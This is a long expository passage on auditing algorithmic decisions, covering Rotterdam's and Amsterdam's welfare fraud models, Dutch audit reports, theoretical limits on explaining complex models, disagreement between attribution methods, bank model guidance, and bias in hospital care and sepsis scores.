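The records also did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud, so the label was a proxy target, a measurable substitute for what the city cared about. In Rotterdam's own evaluation, the model was 50% better than random selection at finding violations. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation for the reporters, called its performance "essentially random guessing". That is too strong if the city's figure is right, but a modest improvement is weak support for scoring every recipient.

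### What Rotterdam's auditors had already warned of

The city's own court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had raised some of these problems in 2021. Its report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") warned that the model might produce biased results by using low literacy as a proxy. The auditors could not trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and found that people called for a review had no good way to see what part the algorithm had played. The city also did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than older methods.

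Rotterdam stopped using the model that year. It later told the journalists it had changed the selection of inputs four times but could not remove the bias. The training code included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city confirmed that it had never used that test but said it had run similar ones.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that people could have identified the biases before the model went into use by examining its input categories and the history of Dutch welfare. The 2021 warning about literacy supports them, since the journalists later found a large effect from Dutch language skills. But a list of inputs does not show how large an effect is or which way it runs. An auditor who saw "gender" and "children" on the list would have had reason to test both, but could not have known that the effect of gender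 would be partly hidden and that most of the apparent effect of parenthood would come from something else.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's difficulties by choosing a more readable model. Its system, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which new welfare applications go to investigators. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

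Developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. Like Rotterdam's model, it was built from many small decision trees, but each tree used only one input. The training program goes through the inputs in turn, many times over, adding a small tree for each one to reduce the remaining error. It then adds up each input's trees to produce a single curve, which shows how much each value of that input raises or lowers the score.

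If p is the score, the standard form of the model with 15 inputs is:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here b is a constant and each f is a curve. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of inputs, and an auditor can inspect each of these terms as a coloured grid.

In an invented example, b is −0.30, an applicant's assets add 0.40, the number of addresses adds 0.25, and the other 13 inputs together subtract 0.10. The total is 0.25, which gives a score of about 0.562. Smart Check's threshold was 0.56, so the application would go to an investigator. With one fewer address, the number of addresses might add only 0.15. The score would then be about 0.537, and the application would pass.

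Without pair terms, the same change in an input changes the total by the same amount for every applicant, so a caseworker could explain the resulting difference by pointing to a single curve. In Rotterdam's model, by contrast, an attribute's effect varies from person to person.

### Smart Check's bias tests

The city tested the first version on applications submitted between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model and its results, the outcomes for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differed as follows:

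| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare better on the measure in the last row, while Dutch applicants fare better on the others, so which group the model appears to favour depends on how fairness is defined, as it did with COMPAS. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

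The city also tested its caseworkers, which owners rarely do before introducing a model. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants.

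To correct the bias by nationality, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. A common formula for the weight of a case from group g with label y is:

weight = P(g) × P(y)/P(g and y)

where P is a share of the training cases. Suppose that 40% of the cases involve non-Western applicants, half of all cases needed investigation, and 24% of all cases were both. Each case that was both then has a weight of 0.4 × 0.5/0.24, or about 0.83. Non-Western cases that needed no investigation make up 16% of the total, and each has a weight of 1.25. After weighting, both groups appear to need investigation equally often.

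Amsterdam's weights followed this pattern. They reduced the influence of non-Western cases that had needed investigation and increased the influence of those that had not. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Other gaps remained or grew. Among applicants who needed no investigation, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and reweighting widened the difference. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment by nationality might conceal unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

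### The live pilot

Several official bodies and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, had persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and exclude age, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to stop. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot from June to August 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was little or no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed: women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

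The published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. The joint investigation reports that they did, while Lighthouse Reports' methodology says that the model fully replaced them, which ruled out a direct comparison. Without a parallel human review, an auditor cannot tell whether caseworkers would have made the same errors on the same applicants.

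Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in November 2023. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's work. The city went back to using caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model.

### Why a readable model surprised its makers

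The curves in an explainable boosting machine show exactly how it turns inputs into scores, but not who will apply next month or how many of those applicants will need investigation. More than half of Smart Check's training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applications.

This difference alone can make a model perform worse than expected. Suppose it flags 70% of applications that need investigation and 30% of those that do not. If half of all applications need investigation, 70% of its flags will be correct. If only a tenth need it, about 21% will be correct, even though none of the curves has changed. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the pilot's threshold was probably too low, and that raising it would have reduced the number of people flagged.

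The reversal of bias is harder to explain. Smart Check had no curve for gender or nationality because its developers had excluded both. Any difference in how it treated groups came from differences in their assets, addresses and other recorded circumstances. To predict that difference, an auditor needs data about the applicants as well as the curves. If the mix of applicants changes, the errors may fall on different people. This may have happened in Amsterdam, but nobody has established that it did.

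Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 men, a gap that could easily arise by chance. If the rate for men was 30%, the model would have wrongly flagged about 293 women and 240 men, a gap much harder to attribute to chance. The percentage difference alone is therefore not enough to judge how strong the pilot's evidence of a new bias was.

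The curves also could not show whether past investigations were a fair record. The city admitted that its staff had used subjective judgement when labelling cases. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled one group more often, training would have built those wrong labels into the curves. An auditor could then read the curves correctly and still mistake past suspicion for actual errors.

The simple models Rudin argues for therefore solve only part of the auditor's problem. Smart Check's readability helped people discuss its inputs and trace individual scores, but only the pilot, the kind of validation Kroll demands, exposed the faults.

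Amsterdam's openness had limits too. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, and the city returned only totals. The reporters had to trust those totals, though they matched internal reports closely enough to give no sign of manipulation. The city also could not fully reproduce its own earlier analysis, including the original split between training and test data.

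### Why the national auditor did not see a black box

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the national government, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Its report *Understanding algorithms* (2021) states that government algorithms were not a black box to its auditors, because they had been able to examine and assess all the algorithms they identified.

This was easier because ministry officials gave the auditors the information they requested and answered their questions. It also helped that most of the algorithms were fairly simple, with no more than 10% classed by the court as sophisticated. But the court had asked ministries to report their most important algorithms, and almost no ministry had a complete list, so its conclusion does not cover systems that ministries overlooked.

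The court also tested three algorithms in detail. These ranged from decision trees to neural networks for facial recognition, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* by Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues. The auditors assessed governance, data, privacy, computer security and ethics. They could do much of this without following every calculation in a neural network, so "not a black box" meant that they could audit the system, even if they could not explain every output.

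Even with official access, the auditors could not establish whether one algorithm met their ethical standards, because its operator had complied with privacy law by not storing the data. Two of the three owners could not show that they had adequate computer controls.

The court's next audit gave a less favourable picture. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes how only three of nine algorithms met all its basic requirements. The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), classes seven of the nine as technically simple and two as complex:

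| | Met all requirements | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | 3 | 4 |
| **Complex** | 0 | 2 |

These numbers are too small to show that complexity caused the failures. If three of the nine had passed at random, both complex algorithms would have failed about 42% of the time. The court also selected algorithms it considered risky, so the results do not represent government algorithms as a whole.

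Many of the failures concerned ordinary management. Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data, and simple rules do not prevent someone from altering that data. Two of the nine had outsourced development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what.

The two complex systems had problems closer to those in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. The National Office for Identity Data could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which created a risk of discrimination. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicted where and when crime was likely. NL Times reported in February 2026 that the police had stopped using it.

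By 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit was less confident about the government's overall knowledge of its AI systems. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 systems that 70 organisations were using or had used. The organisations had not weighed the risks against the opportunities for more than half of the systems, and only 5% were in the public Algorithm Register. The court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. An auditor with full legal access may therefore still miss a harmful system if its owner has not recognised that it needs checking.

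## How short can an explanation of a complex model be?

Rotterdam's decision trees described the city's model exactly but were too long for anyone to hold in mind. Amsterdam's curves were much shorter. Auditors, caseworkers and judges often want something even shorter, such as a sentence or a list of the main factors. But below a certain length, any description of a complex model must be wrong about some cases.

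*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) derives this limit from algorithmic information theory, which measures how much information it takes to describe something. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function, g, that imitates the model, f. Both take the same inputs and give the same kind of output, so an auditor can compare them case by case. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "explanation", because g predicts what the model will do but need not give the reasons that Selbst and Barocas wanted developers to record for the rule.

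### Length, error and duality

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A rule such as "approve when income exceeds £30,000" has a short program. A function with no pattern needs a program that lists the answer for every input. Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a fixed number of bits, because the same translator can be added to any program to run it in the other language.

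An auditor can measure an explanation's error in two ways. For a yes-or-no decision, they are:

- **Average error:** the share of cases arising in practice on which the explanation and the model disagree. Fidelity is 100% minus this share.
- **Worst-case error:** 1 if they disagree on any possible input, and 0 if they agree on all of them.

Rao then defines two quantities:

ε_f(k) = the least error of any explanation of at most k bits

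κ_f(δ) = the least length, in bits, of any explanation with an error of at most δ

An auditor who has room for one page wants to know ε_f(k). An auditor who can tolerate 1% error wants to know κ_f(δ). The duality theorem connects them:

ε_f(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ_f(δ)

Both sides are equivalent to the claim that some explanation of at most k bits has an error of at most δ. Suppose the least error among explanations of at most k bits is at most δ. Only finitely many programs have at most k bits, so one of them achieves this least error. The shortest explanation with an error of at most δ therefore has at most k bits. Conversely, if the shortest such explanation has at most k bits, it is among the candidates for the least error at that length, so the least error is at most δ.

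A model's complexity and explainability can both be read from one curve, which plots the least possible error of an explanation against its length. The height of the curve at a given length shows how closely an explanation of that length can match the model. The length at which the worst-case error reaches zero is the model's Kolmogorov complexity. Two equally complex models can have very different curves before that point, so a short explanation may fit one almost everywhere and the other hardly at all.

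By Rao's complexity gap theorem, if an explanation g is shorter than the shortest program for the model f by more than a fixed constant, then g and f disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the short program for g would also compute f. That is impossible because f has no program that short.

### A credit model with one exception

Suppose a lender's model uses five yes-or-no facts about an applicant. A means that the applicant's income covers the repayments. B, C, D and E mean that the applicant has changed address, job, bank and surname, respectively, in the past year. The model approves the applicant if A is true and rejects them if A is false, but does the opposite when B, C, D and E are all true.

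The five facts have 32 possible combinations, and all four changes occur in two of them. The explanation "approves when A" is therefore wrong on 1 in 16 combinations. Real applicants are not spread evenly over the combinations. If 0.1% of applicants have made all four changes, the explanation is 99.9% faithful in practice but wrong about all of those applicants.

Suppose 100,000 people apply, and 60% can afford the repayments, both among those who have made the four changes and among those who have not. The model refuses 60 people who can afford the loan and approves 40 who cannot. Many of these 100 people may have recently left a marriage, so a lender or regulator would probably want to know about the exception, a material risk that the one-line explanation omits.

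| Description of the model | Facts used | Average error among applicants | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approves everyone" | 0 | 40% | 1 |
| "Approves when A" | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| "Approves when A, but reverses its answer when B, C, D and E all hold" | 5 | 0% | 0 |

The one-line explanation is nearly perfect by average error, and the extra four facts are hardly worth adding. But by worst-case error, the explanation is no better than "approves everyone". An auditor can't tell from average error who bears the mistakes, or from worst-case error whether there is one mistake or thousands.

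A better test measures fidelity separately for each group that matters. Among applicants with all four changes, the fidelity of the one-line explanation is zero. But the auditor has to know which group to check. With five facts, trying all 32 combinations will reveal the exception. With 315 yes-or-no inputs, as many inputs as Rotterdam's model had, the auditor would have about 400 million sets of four to try. If the auditor instead tested 1,000 applicants at random, there would be a 37% chance that none of them had made all four changes. Even if one had, the auditor could easily mistake a single disagreement in 1,000 for noise.

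### What the gap theorem leaves open

The gap theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It amounts to the fact that two functions whose shortest programs have different lengths must differ on at least one input. The theorem does not establish how many inputs they differ on, or which ones.

Rao draws the stronger conclusion that no set of regulations can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The argument shows that some error must remain, but not that it must be large. Its lower bound on worst-case error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, however complex the model is. That difference is a complete reversal for a yes-or-no decision, but only 0.0001 for a risk score reported to four decimal places, an error few lenders would care about.

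The input on which an explanation fails may not matter either, because it could describe an impossible applicant, such as an 18-year-old with a 30-year repayment history. Rao states that an explanation with zero error must be as long as the model's shortest program, whether the error is average or worst-case. This fails for average error if some inputs never occur. If nobody ever made all four changes in the same year, "approves when A" would have an average error of zero and still be shorter than the full rule.

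Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general. Writing a program for a function shows that one of that length exists, but no procedure can determine for every function whether a shorter one exists. An auditor's failure to find a short, accurate explanation of a model therefore doesn't show that there is none, and an owner cannot use failed attempts to prove that the model is too complex to explain.

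Program length is also an imperfect measure of how easily people can understand a program. A few lines of code can scramble a number so thoroughly that nobody could predict the result from reading them. Rao acknowledges that researchers still need measures of complexity that better match human thinking.

Counting shows that few of all possible functions have short explanations. At most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have programs of k bits or less. With five yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^32 possible decision rules, about 4.3 billion, so fewer than one in 2,000 can have an exact description of 20 bits or less. Rao adds that, for a typical random rule, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But for large tables, the published proof supports this only when the explanation is less than about 18% as long as the table. In any case,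 developers train models on data with patterns, so the resulting functions are unlikely to resemble random tables.

### Why size is not complexity

A network with millions of weights may compute a simple function. If its training data contain only one useful pattern, it may learn only to approve when A is true, and that one-line explanation would then be exact. The function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The number of weights gives only an upper limit on that length, because a program that lists all the weights can compute the function, but a much shorter program may do so too.

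Rao considers models in which a small change in an input cannot cause a large jump in the score. One way to explain such a model is to divide each input's range into intervals and give one score for every combination of intervals. With 10 intervals per input, three inputs require 1,000 scores and 15 inputs require 10^15. Rao concludes that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but this method shows only that a table of that size is enough, and a shorter explanation might exist.

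If Amsterdam's Smart Check had no terms for pairs of inputs, 150 numbers could describe its 15 curves at the same level of detail, because the model would add each input's effect separately. This method would not work for Rotterdam's trees, because their inputs interact. To judge whether a model is complex, an auditor should therefore look for interactions before counting its parts.

### Explaining a single decision

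People affected by a decision usually want to know about their own case. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes a local interpretation as one that shows which parts of a single case affected the prediction, whereas a global interpretation shows what matters to the model in general.

Local explanations can be much shorter than global ones. Rao defines local error as the worst error among cases close to the one being explained. By this worst-case measure, the best local explanation of a given length is at least as accurate as the best global one, because an explanation that works everywhere also works near any particular case. Rao also argues that the length of a local explanation barely increases as the neighbourhood grows, but the proof covers only neighbourhoods so small that a single score fits every case in them. In a larger neighbourhood,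 the explanation may need different scores for different parts.

In the credit example, "approves when A" is correct for an applicant who can afford the loan and has made none of the four changes. It is also correct for anyone who differs from that applicant in up to three facts, because the exception requires all four changes. The bank could truthfully give this explanation to nearly all its customers, and an auditor could collect thousands of these explanations without learning that the exception exists.

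For an applicant with all four changes, an equally short explanation is "refuses when A". A customer who learned that the bank refused her a loan because she could afford it would know at once that something was wrong. Local explanations can therefore expose a fault clearly if someone asks about an affected case.

### Questions that are hard to answer even with full access

An auditor with white-box access may still be unable to calculate a local explanation in a reasonable time. Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied how hard it is to answer exact questions about a model's decisions given its full description in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). Computational complexity measures how the calculation grows with the size of the problem, and is distinct from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of a description.

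They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and asked four kinds of question. For the applicant who can afford the loan and has made none of the changes, the questions and answers would be:

- What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? One fact, because the model would refuse if A were false.
- Does a given set of facts settle the decision, whatever the other facts are? A alone does not, but A together with no change of address does.
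- What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? Two facts, such as the pair just given.
- If only some facts are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval? If A is true, 15 out of 16.

These answers are easy to find with five facts. As models grow, the difficulty depends on the type of model:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Fast | Fast | Hard |
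| Whether given facts settle the decision | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Smallest set of facts that settles it | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| Number of combinations approved | Fast | Hard | Hard |

"Fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. It is easy to find the fewest inputs that must be reversed to change a linear model's decision, because each input has a fixed weight. The auditor reverses the inputs one at a time, starting with the one that most strongly supports the decision, until the decision changes. In a neural network, the effect of reversing one input can depend on the others, so this method may fail.

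These results support the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than the other models, but they do not give a simple ranking of those others. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for a decision tree, which people can read. Counting approvals exactly is hard for linear models, but a fast method can closely approximate the count. Such an approximation is not generally possible for networks. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that depth makes networks harder to explain. Under a further assumption, and with limits on the precision of the weights, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six.

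Their results concern the hardest cases in each class, so an auditor may find a particular network easy to analyse. They also do not measure how well people understand a model. Later work has applied the same approach to other models. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers the family that includes Smart Check, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) covers models that combine many smaller ones, as Rotterdam's did.

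### When explanations of the same decision disagree

Because exact answers can be hard to compute, practitioners often use feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to a particular decision. Two widely used tools are LIME, which fits a small linear model to the original model's outputs on altered versions of the case, and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the inputs. Other methods measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

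These methods can contradict each other even when each calculation is correct. Suppose an applicant in the credit example can afford the loan but has made all four changes, so the model refuses the application. One method reverses only A. The model would then approve the application, so A counts against the applicant.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which average over many comparisons. In this example, the calculation could start with an applicant for whom all five facts are false, then make them true one at a time in every possible order. In four-fifths of the orders, A comes before at least one of the changes and turns a refusal into an approval. In the other fifth, A comes last and turns an approval into a refusal. Its average effect is:

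4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × (−1) = 0.6

By this method, A counts in the applicant's favour. Both answers are correct, but they address different questions, so a bank that reported only one could mislead the applicant.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

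They then compared six attribution methods. One test used records of 4,937 defendants and a neural network with only seven inputs, trained to predict whether COMPAS would rate each person high or low risk. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 sometimes ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders, which gave a negative rank correlation. With a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words.

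When the researchers divided photographs into regions, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But the rankings from two methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of only 0.001. How closely methods agree can therefore depend on how finely someone divides the input.

Disagreement was also similar or stronger for neural networks compared with simpler logistic regressions. It was stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs than on the COMPAS data, which had seven. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may increase with model complexity, but their evidence is limited to a few models and datasets.

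In a separate study, they showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and one of the slope-based methods in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or publication date, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, only two suggested measuring fidelity.

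An auditor should be especially wary of choosing between explanations by intuition. If a model has learned something no person would expect, an explanation that reveals it will look less plausible than one that omits it. An owner who is free to choose the explanation method can also submit whichever explanation makes the model look most harmless.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This could make explanations easier to use, but agreement does not prove they are complete. For almost every applicant in the credit example, two methods could agree that A decided the outcome, and neither would reveal the exception.

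### What bank supervisors say about credit models

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to and to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans that may fail. Supervisors therefore have to decide how much explanation to demand. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, reports that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain AI models used for critical activities. The paper cites the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo as having used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

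The paper, which gives its authors' own views, reports that few national authorities had issued specific guidance on managing model risks, and that much of the guidance implied a need for explanation without mentioning it. It also warns that tools for explaining complex models can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading, which agrees with the findings on attribution.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to accept less explanation in return for better performance, if banks assess the risks properly and add safeguards. For capital calculations, they suggest limiting complex models to certain types of risk, or setting a floor on the results so that a model cannot reduce a bank's capital requirement too far. A floor would limit the damage from an undetected fault, but would not protect an individual borrower. In the credit example, the 60 wrongful refusals might not noticeably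 affect the bank's capital.

American regulators have defined explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has described it as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Both definitions leave room for disagreement because neither sets a maximum length or an acceptable error. Rao recommends that regulators specify both limits, because a rule that demands an error of at most δ in fewer than κ_f(δ) bits is impossible to meet. Since nobody can generally calculate κ_f(δ), a regulator would have to test actual explanations to judge what is feasible. The credit example suggests that regulators should also specify the groups in which a bank must measure the error.

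In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. They also withdrew a handbook booklet that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had credited with updating the 2011 guidance to cover AI.

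The new guidance is not binding. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* says the guidance covers other AI models but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It therefore applies to a credit score built from decision trees, but not to a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and writes a recommendation.

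## Two hospital risk scores whose faults appeared in patient records

A short, perfectly accurate explanation of a model can still hide a fault in what the developers chose to have the model predict. Researchers found such a fault in a score that American hospitals use to decide which patients to offer extra care, after comparing the scores with medical records. Other researchers used the same method to test a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and neither group had to follow the model's calculations.

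### A care score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial scores to choose who should join. By industry estimates, such scores cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used scores.

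At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit.

The developers trained the score to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The developers used future cost as a proxy for the need for care, which seemed reasonable because sicker people usually cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money.

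It disadvantaged Black patients in four steps:

1. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, by an average of $1,801 a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions.
2. From the previous year's claims, the model correctly predicted that they would cost less again.
3. The hospital treated predicted cost as a measure of need, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.
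4. Because the thresholds were the same for everyone, healthier white patients qualified ahead of sicker Black patients.

In an invented example, each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a white patient's annual costs, and a Black patient with the same conditions costs $1,800 less per year. A forecast of $8,000 then corresponds to 4 conditions for white patients and 4.9 for Black patients. This gap can arise even if race is not an input to the model, because the claims already reflect the difference in spending.

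Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the lower costs. Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* reprints the study for students alongside a comment by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, who point out that treatment people cannot get is, by definition, cheaper. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

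### What the health records showed

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The researchers asked whether Black and white patients with the same score went on to have the same outcomes. If R is the score, Y is an outcome and E is an average, the score treats the groups alike for that outcome when:

E(Y | R, Black) = E(Y | R, white)

This was roughly true when Y was cost, but not when Y was illness:

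| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Laboratory results and vital signs showed the same pattern as the count of conditions. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. Obermeyer and colleagues used mortality estimates from earlier research to calculate that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

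They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing white patients above the threshold with less healthy Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably achieve a smaller increase, because it would have to predict patients' health over the coming year, while the simulation used their actual health in that year.

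A more practical test was to retrain. The researchers built three models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. They tested each on a third of the data that they had kept out of training. The top 3% of patients under each model differed as follows:

| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
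| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group. But the patients it selected accounted for less of the total cost, so switching would have been worse for a hospital that mainly wanted to find its most expensive patients.

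Doctors could correct for the score when deciding whether to enrol the patients referred to them, but they corrected little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

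### Why explaining the forecast would have shown nothing wrong

Suppose an auditor had an explanation of the care score with 100% fidelity, meaning that it matched the score for every patient. It might list high past spending, several diagnoses and certain medicines as factors that raised the score. Every part would be true and medically sensible, and race would not appear. The explanation would describe a model doing what its developers had asked.

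Testing the score against its specification would not have revealed the racial bias either, because the score showed no such bias in predicting cost. A Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

The most useful fact about the model's design was that its target, "risk", meant next year's spending. An auditor who knew this could have asked which patients receive less care than they need. But the auditor would also have needed a measure of health that was not based on spending to find that the difference in health at the threshold for automatic enrolment amounted to a whole chronic condition.

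### A sepsis alert that missed two-thirds of cases

Epic Systems sells software for keeping medical records. Its Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients' sepsis risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and alerts staff when a score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. The first version was a logistic regression. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. A trained reader can follow the weighted sum in a logistic regression, so the model, like COMPAS, was opaque mainly because its owner kept it secret.

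Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis prediction model. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) cites a Wired report that Epic had told customers the model was highly accurate, although it had not been independently validated. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

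They measured discrimination, or how well a score separates patients with a condition from those without it. The usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan figure was 0.63.

The alerts, which Michigan Medicine set at a score of 6, divided the hospitalisations as follows:

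| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

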